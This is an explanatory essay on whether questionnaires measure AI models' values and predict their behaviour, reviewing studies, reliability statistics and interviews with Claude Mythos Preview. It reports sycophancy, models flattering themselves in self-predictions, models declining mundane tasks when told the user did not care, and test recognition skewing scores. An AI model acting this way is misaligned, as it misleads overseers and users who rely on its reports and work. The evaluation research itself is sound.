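That average is near zero because strong positive and negative similarities cancel out. Similarity was −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one, and −0.69 for the right-wing persona and 0.65 for the left-wing one. Men's and women's differences from the whole sample are exact opposites because the two groups make up the whole sample. A male persona therefore moved the models' profiles towards women's values, almost as clearly as a female persona did. The log-probabilities apparently depended on whether there was a persona prompt and hardly at all on its content.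 Researchers could find that a simulated conservative's questionnaire answers match real conservatives' convincingly and still get unrepresentative text when they ask the same persona for advice.

Han and colleagues also found exaggerated group differences in ratings of the prepared answers. GPT-4o's left-wing and right-wing personas differed by 0.74 points on hedonism, compared with 0.03 points between real left-wing and right-wing people.

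### Desirable answers and familiar questions

Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show human-like social desirability bias in surveys. The general pattern of scores fits that finding. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, while early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on traits like narcissism. In the study by Song and colleagues, neuroticism was the lowest-scoring of the five traits in all eight models, and power was the lowest-scoring value in seven.

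Comparing the four base models with their tuned versions gives a rough idea of how much tuning contributes to the scores. Tuning raised scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness by an average of 0.88 points on the answer scale. The corresponding standardised log-probability scores rose in seven cases, fell in five and did not change on average.

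A high benevolence score may be accurate, because the training that produces it could also make a model write kinder replies. Benevolence also ranked first in the log-probability profiles of seven of the eight models, although text length may have influenced the ranking. The evidence of distortion is stronger for power, which ranked higher in the log-probabilities than in the long questionnaire for every model.

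Reverse-coded items can reveal a different habit, agreeing with everything. The longer Big Five questionnaire has 44 items, and the 16 that are reverse-coded are spread unevenly across the traits. A model that strongly agreed with every statement would score 4.2 out of 5 on openness, where only two of ten items are reverse-coded, 3.5 on extraversion and neuroticism, and 3.2 on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The eight models' low neuroticism and mostly high agreeableness don't fit this pattern, so indiscriminate agreement cannot be the main explanation for their personality scores. Reverse-coding does not guard against desirable answers, because a respondent who wants to look good will reject "starts quarrels with others" and accept "is helpful and unselfish with others".

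The 40-item values questionnaire has no reverse-coded items. Qwen 3 30B gave five of the ten values the highest possible score of 6, while Qwen 2.5 7B gave none of them more than 2.67. A researcher can subtract each model's overall average before comparing the models, but that can't recover an order among the five values tied at 6.

Published questionnaires are probably in the training data as well, along with scoring keys and discussions of what each item measures. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 study by several of the same researchers that found evidence of this contamination. Memorised material could raise or lower a score, depending on which answers the model saw, and would tend to make answers to related items agree. But models can recognise a questionnaire's constructs without having seen it before. A program that only compares the meanings of sentences matched 77% to 81% of the items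 to the right construct.

The recognition experiment shows only that a model can name the construct when asked, not that it notices a test unprompted and changes its answers. The rewritten items and the comparison of base and tuned models suggest that the wording does influence ordinary answers, but neither shows that a model identifies the questionnaire as a test.

| Source of distortion | Effect on scores | Effect on consistency |
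|---|---|---|
| Socially desirable answers | Raises benevolence and agreeableness, lowers power and neuroticism | Falsely raises it, even with reverse-coded items |
| Agreement with everything | Raises scores where few items are reverse-coded, otherwise pulls them towards the midpoint | Lowers it where items are reverse-coded; can falsely raise it where none are |
| Questionnaires in the training data | Raises or lowers them, depending on the remembered answers | Probably raises it falsely |
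| Recognition of the construct | Usually moves them in the desirable direction | Falsely raises it |

None of these studies tested the authoritarianism scales in the Ethics Engine, but the attitude behind the items on those scales is just as easy to recognise, as in the call for "law and order instead of more civil rights". The models' low right-wing scores in the Edinburgh run could reflect a tendency that also shapes what the models write about protest or policing. They could equally reflect training to reject statements that sound authoritarian. A high alpha would not distinguish between these explanations, because both predict consistent answers.

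*Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* recommends a more modest use of questionnaires, to describe how models respond under set prompts and to compare models, without assuming that a model has psychological traits in the human sense. On this reading, the Edinburgh result means that three models rejected most authoritarian statements under a neutral prompt, which an automated survey can establish well. But a researcher who reads the result this way can no longer use fifty years of research on authoritarian people to interpret the score.

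## Do a model's answers predict what it does?

A company that lets a model draft policing policy because it scored low on authoritarianism is predicting how the model will behave. That prediction could be right even if the questionnaire is a poor measure of authoritarianism in models, as long as scores rise and fall with the behaviour. The case for replacing behavioural assessment with a survey depends on this predictive validity. Researchers who observe behaviour have to build realistic tasks, run them many times and judge the results, whereas giving one model the 61 authoritarianism items costs about six dollars at most.

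Song and colleagues compared questionnaire profiles with the log-probabilities of prepared answers. The studies below compare questionnaire answers with what models choose or write. Their findings concern how to interpret scores, and apply equally whether the survey is automated or a researcher types in every question.

Most of them report a correlation, r, which is hard to picture as a forecast. Suppose one of two models scores higher on a survey. If scores and behaviour both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the same model also shows more of the behaviour is

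1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

| Correlation | Chance of ranking two models correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

### Personality scores and five behaviours

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, September 2025) compared models' answers about their personalities with their behavior. (A different team wrote *Value Portrait*.) The team gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation, or self-control in pursuit of goals. It then gave the same models tasks it had adapted from psychology experiments.

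| Behaviour | Task | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards win points and bad ones lose them | Number of cards |
| Social bias | Match names or words for two social groups with good and bad attributes | Strength of the preference |
| Knowing what one knows | Answer factual questions and state a level of confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
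| Steady confidence | Review the same answers and state confidence again | Change in confidence |
| Sycophancy (going along with a user's opinion) | Answer a moral dilemma, then see it again with a user's opposite view | Whether the answer changes |

Han and colleagues tested each model under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repeated run. For every pair of trait and behaviour, they estimated whether the behaviour rose or fell as the trait increased, then checked whether research on people found the same direction. In people, for example, more self-regulation goes with less risk-taking. Directions chosen at random would match half the time.

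The match between answers and behaviour ranged from 45% to 62% by trait and from 45% to 57% by behaviour. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored 43% to 50%. Larger models scored somewhat higher, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen 235B, but only Qwen 235B was clearly above chance. Six traits and five behaviours give at most 30 directions per model, and 30 coin tosses would land between about 32% and 68% heads 95% of the time.

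This measure is stricter in one way than prediction requires. If a model's risk-taking reliably rose with its self-regulation score, the questionnaire would predict its behaviour, but the study would count this as a mismatch because people show the opposite pattern. The design also makes prediction difficult, because a single instruction-tuned model gives much the same answers in all 27 runs, and the small differences between them may be mostly noise.

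A second experiment avoids that problem by using persona prompts to change the scores substantially. Prompts describing an agreeable character strongly raised self-reported agreeableness under all three prompting methods, but their effect on sycophancy ranged from slightly negative to modestly positive. Prompts describing a self-regulated character raised self-regulation scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking. A researcher who checked these personas only with a questionnaire would have concluded that they worked.

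### From statements to situations

A poor match between a model's answer to a statement about self-control and its play in a card game may only mean that the researchers chose a task too distantly related to the statement. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used more closely related tasks. Their situational judgement tests describe a situation and offer a choice of actions, and they built each situation from the questionnaire statement it was supposed to test.

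The researchers started with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Because assistants mostly give advice, they turned each statement into a recommendation. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became advice to do this when upset at someone. They dropped statements that couldn't be turned into advice, such as those about sweating when anxious. A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each of the remaining 155 statements, each with one action that followed the advice and one that went against it.

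Three people checked every dilemma, and the 8% that drew at least one objection were removed. When the researchers secretly shuffled the statements in a sample of 100, the rejection rate rose to 87%, so the checkers were comparing each statement with its situation. Ten more people then chose the better action in each of the 2,262 remaining dilemmas.

In one dilemma, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking. That recommendation would directly contradict a model's stated preference for thinking before acting, and no theory of personality is needed to see the contradiction.

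However, the comparison with self-reports used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so it left out cases like this one. When nearly everyone agrees, a model may follow the obvious norm whatever its general tendency. For example, a model that usually recommends seeing the other side's point of view could reasonably advise against it when the other side is harmful.

Even in this closely matched test, the self-reports of 25 models predicted their advice poorly. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the seven-point impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Ranking the models by self-report often failed to predict how they ranked by advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with one statement than another did not reliably go with more advice of that kind, and for several traits it tended to go with less.

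The failure of the rankings is more informative than the gap on impulsiveness, because there is no reason to expect a 4 on the questionnaire to correspond to impulsive advice in half of the dilemmas. That share depends on how tempting the writer made the impulsive option, and a set with fewer flash sales might have brought it below half. Taubenfeld and colleagues chart the relationships but don't give correlation coefficients, so it is hard to compare the strength of these relationships with other results.

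The dilemmas also required models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences, because most models otherwise hedged. The results therefore describe the advice a user gets after insisting on a clear answer.

There may also have been few differences between models to predict. When ten large models from different series each answered the same dilemma once, they agreed at least 83% of the time on average, even where people split evenly. If models mostly give the same advice, a survey can hardly rank them by it, even when their answers are honest.

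### A questionnaire written for models

All of these traits come from research on people, so the questionnaires might fail only because they ask about the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation by writing 300 items about known habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. He derived five traits from the answers and named them responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scales were very consistent, with alphas of at least 0.93.

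To measure behaviour, he gave each model 20 ordinary requests that left room for these habits and collected five replies to each. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. The correlations below compare the models' own scores with these ratings.

| Trait | Correlation across 25 models |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 |
| Deference | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 |
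| Average | 0.09 |

By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.09 means ranking two models correctly about 53% of the time. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain most of the failure. Noise limits the correlation to roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. For guardedness the reliability was 0.62, so a perfect questionnaire could have reached about 0.78, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

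Verbosity is a possible exception. Its ratings were noisier, which limited the attainable correlation to about 0.56, so 0.40 is a large part of what was possible. But with only 25 models, the estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.70). The verbosity score also correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

Changing the vocabulary therefore did not close the gap, and the questions remained broad. An item about what a model "tends" to do still covers many situations, and the main reply to *The Personality Illusion* criticizes that breadth.

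### Broad traits and specific intentions

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), much the same team as before, reply in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that broad traits also predict single acts poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. An extravert is more sociable than an introvert over a year, but may still stay home on a given night. By that standard, a low correlation in a model need not show that its words and actions are unconnected.

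Psychologists predict single acts better by asking about intentions than about general traits. According to the theory of planned behaviour, a person's intention to act depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have over what they do, and the intention leads to the act. Questions about intentions name the act and its circumstances. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

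The researchers tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence and implicit bias. For each behaviour, the questionnaire asked about one of two policies, such as playing to avoid losses or playing for gains. The two policies and 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt gave about 54 pairs of answers and behaviour for each model and task.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The average correlation was 0.40 for the first three behaviours. For the Big Five, it was only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same three, even with the best trait for each. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction. So the choice of questionnaire can explain part of the earlier failure.

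### The earlier answer as a prompt

A model's answers can be linked to its later behaviour in the same conversation in two ways. Something stable in the model can shape both, which Kocielnik and colleagues call common-cause coupling. The answers can also prime the behaviour, because they are now part of the prompt. If a model has just written that it intends to keep to its judgement when a user disagrees, that sentence can make it stand firm, much as an instruction would.

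To distinguish priming from a common cause, the researchers ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. Neither could then prime the model's responses in the other, but any link due to a common cause should remain. They also checked whether the model's behaviour stayed the same when the questionnaire was no longer in view.

| Behaviour | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire in view |
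|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Sycophancy is a clear case of priming. The models' answers about it were fairly stable between conversations (0.59), but their behaviour was not, and the two were linked only when the answers were in the prompt. A researcher who put a questionnaire and a sycophancy test in the same chat would therefore find a respectable correlation, but would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves in chats without the questionnaire.

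The honesty results are the best evidence that a model's answers and behavior have a common cause. Models that endorsed careful confidence more strongly under some settings also showed it more under those settings in a separate conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues treat this as provisional because the two honesty policies are not opposites, so one of their checks does not work. The link between answers and behavior across conversations also depends on a few models. Over all tasks, it stayed positive only for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen 235B, which stood out in the earlier study, it fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

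For implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped matching. The researchers count this as agreement with theory because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. The scoring may offer a simpler explanation. To make the two policies comparable, the researchers reverse the sign of the behavioural score depending on the policy. A model that always stereotyped to the same degree would then show a strong negative correlation if it merely endorsed the unbiased policy more than the other. The model's behaviour was in fact almost constant. Under either explanation, someone who relied on the stated intention would underestimate the bias.

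These are also correlations within a model, across changes in its settings. They show whether Claude 4.5 Haiku behaves more honestly under settings where it values honesty more, but not whether a model that values honesty more than another behaves more honestly. A company choosing between two models needs evidence from comparisons between models.

When persona prompts for 30 invented characters replaced the settings, self-reports became more stable between conversations in three quarters of the cases. But the link did not return in any model that had lost it, and the link for honesty weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

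### Asking a model to predict itself

If intentions predict behavior better than traits because they are more specific, even more specific questions might predict it better still. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way under particular conditions. In one of the nine tests, a user challenges the model's correct answers to exam questions, and the model may abandon them. Each exam subject is a condition, so if a model gives in more often on law than on chemistry, for example, it should predict that difference if it has good self-knowledge.

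Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions about itself with several alternatives. Their study had 12 entries, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The model on capable AI in general, from a description | 0.16 |
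| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions improved models' forecasts, but asking about the model itself did not. A model's forecasts also matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models answer from a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Newer and larger models were not detectably better at direct self-report, though the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

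A positive correlation in other studies may therefore not be evidence of self-knowledge. If most models give in more often on law than on chemistry, any model whose answers reflect that general pattern will seem to predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar cite five earlier studies in which stated preferences or values did predict behaviour in particular settings, including one from the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that these studies did not compare the models' answers with predictions made without consulting the model. In their own tests, the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour much better than its own answers did. However, that average cannot predict what is peculiar to a model, and on some tests, including those where models act as agents under company rules, most of the variation was peculiar to the model.

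Self-reports were also biased. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would give in to a user's challenge 0% of the time in every exam subject.

### Values and ready-made actions

Unlike the tests above, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) examines values in the sense of Schwartz's theory. It covers 56 of them, such as equality and social power, in 132 scenarios, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. The researchers first asked a model how far it agreed with a value in a scenario. In a separate task, they had it choose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. For the value of social power and the topic of health, one action begins, "I make decisions for my family about which health care provider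 to visit".

Shen and colleagues report substantial gaps between models' answers and what they do. Their main measure is the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. The best of the seven models, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 0.56, with 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.18.

But statement and action actually matched in 84.5% of GPT-4o-mini's 7,392 cases. The F1 score is much lower because it is based on the rarer cases of disagreement and gives no credit when the model agrees with a value and acts on it. Working back from the F1 score and the number of mismatches gives roughly this division:

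| GPT-4o-mini's statement | Chose the action that expresses the value | Chose the action that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the value | about 5,510 | 415 |
| Disagrees with the value | 729 | about 740 |

The model chose the action that rejects a value about 7% of the time after agreeing with the value and 50% after disagreeing. The correlation is nearly 0.5, far higher than most results in this section. But always predicting the action that expresses the value, without using the survey, would also have been right in about 84% of cases, so the survey is informative mainly about the minority of values that the model rejects.

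The match is close partly because the second task is easy to connect with the survey. A language model wrote each action to express or reject a named value, so the model under test can choose by recognising the value in the sentence, without having to act on it in a task that never mentions it. The second task therefore barely measures behaviour and is close to being another questionnaire.

### Training a model on survey answers

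Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, changed models' survey answers to see whether their behaviour would also change. The abstract of the first version, titled *Survey-to-Behavior*, reported substantial shifts; the revised version emphasises that the shifts depend heavily on the model and the value.

The researchers wrote 594 descriptions of Schwartz's ten values and recorded how three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rated them from 1 to 6. To weaken one value, they trained a copy of the model to rate that value's descriptions 1 and keep its usual ratings for the other nine. They trained a control copy the same way, but on the model's usual ratings for all ten values. On descriptions outside the training set, the target value's ratings fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, and the other values' ratings changed by 0.2 to 0.6.

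They then tested the copies on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, the writer refuses a friend a large loan after getting out of debt. A model that cares less about security should be readier to blame the writer. The measure of change is

gain = change in P(expected verdict) − change in P(opposite verdict) + 0.5 × change in P(remaining verdict)

If training moves 9 percentage points from "not to blame" to "to blame", that counts as a gain of 18 points. The average gain was 5.1 points for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3. Five of the seven values with enough posts shifted in the expected direction in all three models. Conformity did not shift in the expected direction in any of them, although training had lowered its survey ratings.

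Wording explained part of that failure. The descriptions of conformity were mostly about obeying and holding back. When the researchers rewrote them in terms of active choices, the average gain became positive in all three models. In text adventure games, copies with weakened achievement scored fewer points than the control, as one would expect, but weakening power had mixed effects.

So training on survey answers can change behaviour. It doesn't follow that an untrained model's survey score is informative, and a small model of the situation shows why. Let *c* be a disposition that affects both survey answers and behaviour, *u* whatever affects only the answers, such as a habit of denying bad traits, and *w* whatever affects only behaviour:

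survey score = c + u

behaviour = c + w

If training raises *c* by 2, both the score and the behaviour rise by 2. But suppose that across many models that have not had this training, *c* has a variance of 1, while *u* and *w* each have a variance of 9. If the three are independent, the correlation between score and behaviour is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. The survey barely predicts how these models' behaviour differs, even though *c* affects both score and behaviour, because most of the differences in scores come from *u*. The original result for conformity suggests that training can also change *u* alone.

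Nie and colleagues' experiment is therefore useful to a developer who wants to change a model. For a researcher surveying a finished model, it shows only that a shared disposition is possible. To find out how much of the score that disposition accounts for, the researcher would have to compare untrained models' scores with their behaviour, as Contreras did.

### What a score allows one to predict

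A survey score is a reasonable basis for predicting how a model will answer similar questions in the same format. But the Edinburgh scores are not enough to rank GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok by how they would write about policing, and none of the studies above tested authoritarianism.

The evidence that a model's answers predict its behaviour is strongest when the question names the act and the answer stays in the conversation. An operator could meet these conditions by having a model state its intentions at the start of each session, but the questionnaire would then shape the behaviour rather than forecast what the model does without it. Across separate conversations, honesty about confidence is the most promising case, and only for some models. A model's denial that it would behave harmfully is very weak evidence, because self-reports consistently err on the flattering side.

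A team that wants to replace observation with a survey can try to validate the survey for one behaviour at a time. It would choose the behaviour first, write questions about it, and compare the model's answers with what the model does in separate conversations. It should also check that the answers predict the model's behaviour better than the average behaviour of other models does.

The number of models available limits how weak a correlation a study can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 between answers and behavior across models, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 47 models. For a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 194. The models should not be closely related, since versions from one developer tend to behave similarly.

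## How sound is a researcher's own assessment?

A survey score that shifts with the wording and predicts behaviour poorly may still be the best measurement available, if a researcher's own judgement is worse. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) call human evaluation noisy, though they note that researchers have long considered it the gold standard. They hired 2,104 people to compare pairs of chatbot conversations, had at least three of them judge each pair, and averaged the scores. Those people only had to decide which conversation they preferred, which is probably easier than deciding which values a reply expresses.

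A researcher can rate text by hand with a codebook, which replaces the program's scoring, or hold an open conversation with the model, which also replaces the program's questions.

### Rating answers with a codebook

A codebook is a set of written rules for sorting text into categories. Suppose a researcher has 100 policy statements by one model and wants to know how many endorse submission to authority. Her codebook would define submission, give clear and borderline examples, and settle questions such as whether a statement counts if it only reports that a government demands obedience. Two or more people then label every statement without seeing each other's labels. They resolve disagreements by discussion or by bringing in another person to label the statement.

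The first version of the labeling guidelines usually needs revision. Elangovan and colleagues recommend that experts label a small set independently, measure how well they agree, and revise the guidelines if agreement is low. They trace systematic disagreement to unclear guidelines, complex tasks, unsuitable raters, too few raters or items, and rating scales themselves. But revision can improve agreement without making the labels valid. Raters would agree very well on a rule that counts any praise of the police as authoritarian aggression, but their labels would not measure authoritarian aggression.

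### Cohen's kappa

Raters also agree by luck. If two people each label 10% of statements as submissive, completely at random, they will still agree on about 82% of them, because both say "no" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two raters have labelled the 100 policy statements:

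| | Rater 2: submissive | Rater 2: not submissive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: submissive | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Rater 1: not submissive | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The raters agree on 6 + 84 = 90 statements. Chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49, which is moderate by a common convention. Most of the agreement comes from easy cases. Both raters found submission in only 6 of the 16 statements where at least one of them did. If each rater had found submission in half of the statements, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

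How much this disagreement matters depends on how the ratings are used. Rater 1 would report that 12% of the model's statements are submissive and Rater 2 that 10% are, so either could tell this model from one that scores 40%. The disagreement would be a much bigger problem for a team that wanted to find the submissive statements and train the model not to write them, because the raters mostly disagree about which statements are submissive.

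On a seven-point scale, plain kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 1 and 7, so researchers often use a weighted version that gives partial credit for close ratings. Other studies report reliability instead. In Contreras's study, the reliability of people's ratings works out to only about 0.31 for verbosity, half that for guardedness. Verbosity doesn't seem harder to judge than authoritarianism.

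Averaging the ratings of several people makes an assessment more reliable. The formula for Cronbach's alpha also gives the reliability of an average rating, with raters in place of items. If the ratings of any two people correlate at 0.4, the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.87. But averaging reduces only the errors that raters do not share.

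### Noise and shared bias

One person's judgement also varies over time. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval. Ratings were more consistent for items that people thought were very good or very bad. If the same holds for ratings of values, they will be least consistent for answers that balance both sides.

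Raters are likely to share a bias called the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences their judgement of particular qualities. People tend to find fluent text more truthful, for example, and could find a smooth essay in favour of emergency powers more moderate than a clumsy one with the same content. Researchers often overlook this problem, even when they are assessing factual accuracy. Of 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals, nine used Likert ratings to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

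A rater who knows which model wrote a reply may let the model's reputation influence the score. If she expects Grok to be authoritarian and adds a point to every doubtful reply, and three replies in ten are doubtful, Grok's average rises by 0.3. Elangovan and colleagues advise shuffling the replies so that their order does not reveal the model. Hiding the name may not be enough, because models have recognisable habits. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 opened 54% of its answers to questions about its own circumstances with "This is a question I". A rater who had read a dozen of those answers could recognise the model by that opening.

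Other researchers can rarely check the result. Elangovan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fewer than 5% of human evaluations are repeatable. The rest may still have reached correct conclusions, since a study can be unrepeatable simply because nobody recorded the instructions. An automated survey is easier to repeat because anyone with the code and access to the same model can run it again.

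### Do readers see the values that people hold?

Raters who agree can still be wrong about what a text expresses. Before they built *Value Portrait*, Han and colleagues tested this on two existing collections of texts with value labels. People had labelled the texts in ValueNet, and a language model had labelled those in FULCRA.

The researchers drew 20 items at random from each collection and showed each item to 40 people. For ValueNet, participants answered yes or no to whether they would do or say what the text described. For FULCRA, they rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to respond as a character in a dialogue did. Participants in both cases also filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. A label passed if people's scores on that value had a correlation above 0.3 with their endorsement of the text.

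Only one of the 20 ValueNet labels and two of the 20 FULCRA labels passed. In one case, annotators had linked a sentence about buying someone gifts from Amazon Prime to universalism, but people who valued universalism were less likely to endorse the sentence. Han and colleagues conclude that the failed labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes.

That conclusion is too strong for a test of this size. If every label had a true correlation of 0.3, a test with 40 people would find a statistically significant correlation for only about nine labels in 20. Far fewer passed, which is evidence against the labels, but that result would be less surprising if the true correlations were around 0.1 or 0.2.

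The standard is also shaky. Han and colleagues tested each item for correlation with ten values. If no text were related to any value and the ten tests were independent, about eight items in 20 would still show at least one significant correlation. They found nine such items in ValueNet and 11 in FULCRA, so many of the correlations they used to judge the labels could be due to chance.

The two methods also measure different things. A reader judges what a text advocates, while a correlation shows what kind of person likes it. One *Value Portrait* answer describes love as a mixture of emotional connection, shared experience and dedication. People who valued power tended to find it closer to their own thoughts (0.33), and people who valued benevolence found it less close (−0.31). A reader would be unlikely to label that answer as a desire for power. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers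 meant to express a particular value, only 11.25% matched the intended one, so even deliberate expressions of a value usually fail this kind of test.

If a researcher wants to know what a model's writing conveys to its readers, their judgement is what matters, provided they agree. If she wants to infer a disposition behind the writing, as psychologists do with questionnaires, the test gives her good reason to distrust an annotator's label. It gives no reason to prefer human labels to a model's, because one and two passes out of 20 are too few to rank them.

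### Interviews with Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented interviews by outside experts are with Claude models. Developers describe a model and their tests of it in a report called a system card. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was its first to include an assessment of model welfare, meaning the interests a model might have and how it describes its situation. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers three sets of interviews by people. These interviews were about the model's character and its view of itself, and hardly at all about politics, but a researcher who interviewed a model about authority would face the same difficulties.

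| Interviewer | Extent | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Outside psychiatrist | About 20 hours with an early version | Psychodynamic sessions |
| Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation | 259 interviews with two intermediate versions | Manual interviews, with automated tests alongside |
| Anthropic's own researchers | 3 interviews | The model received internal documents and a draft of the card, and could ask questions |

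A psychodynamic assessment looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts by encouraging people to say whatever comes to mind. The psychiatrist held three or four half-hour sessions a week, and kept each four to six hours of sessions in one conversation so the model could refer back to them. The core concerns that emerged were aloneness and discontinuity, uncertainty about identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization" with high impulse control, and expected the model to function well but suppress distress for the sake of performance.

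Eleos found that the model was much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4. It freely used the language of experience, but with hedges, and expressed calm about its short-lived existence and lack of autonomy. It consistently asked for lasting memory, more self-knowledge and a weaker tendency to hedge.

Anthropic considers that Eleos largely confirmed Anthropic's findings. But the two outside assessments differ on a central point. The psychiatrist named discontinuity as a core concern, while Eleos reported equanimity about it. The request for memory is consistent with both descriptions. The assessments may differ because the assessors worked with different versions of the model, or because a method designed to uncover inner conflict is likely to find some. Only one psychiatrist took part, so agreement between raters, such as a kappa, can't be calculated. The prediction of suppressed distress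 is especially hard to test because it fits a model that never shows distress as well as one that occasionally does.

### What a follow-up question can reveal

An interviewer can follow up on an answer that a survey would have to accept. When Eleos asked the model whether it was conscious, it said it was uncertain, but it usually gave a qualified yes when they pressed for a more definite answer.

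People can also notice things they did not set out to measure, whereas a survey only includes questions that somebody has already thought of. One version of the model brought up, unprompted, its reluctance to write "corporate positivity-speak". Eleos then tested this separately and found that the model wrote such text without protest when instructed to, but declined many of these tasks if told that the user did not care whether they got done. It did not do this with other mundane tasks.

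Researchers can use the same experiment to distinguish a refusal from a position. A model that declines a task may be unable to do it, may be following a rule or may prefer not to, and changing the circumstances helps to show which. Just reading the replies can also reveal a lot. Röttger and colleagues read the replies that their scoring had to treat as invalid and found few real refusals.

A researcher who interviews a model can also correct its misunderstandings. Anthropic had another Claude model interview Mythos Preview, and warns that some of the opinions expressed may rest on wrong assumptions because neither model had been told about Mythos Preview's actual situation. In the three manual interviews, researchers supplied the missing documents and answered questions. Mythos Preview then disputed the card's conclusion that it hedged too much, maintaining that its uncertainty was justified.

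### The interviewer's influence

A researcher who presses a model for an answer may also influence what it says. The model's move from "uncertain" to "yes" might reveal a view it had held back, or it might show the model giving in to an insistent questioner, and we can't tell which from the transcript alone. The psychiatrist described Claude as hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word, so every other finding from those sessions may also reflect the therapist's influence.

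To test the effect of leading questions, Anthropic had the automated interviewer push models in a positive or a negative direction. Mythos Preview was somewhat swayed but usually kept its core position, and it resisted better than Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Human interviewers seldom know how strongly their questions lead, and few would repeat an interview with the opposite slant to check.

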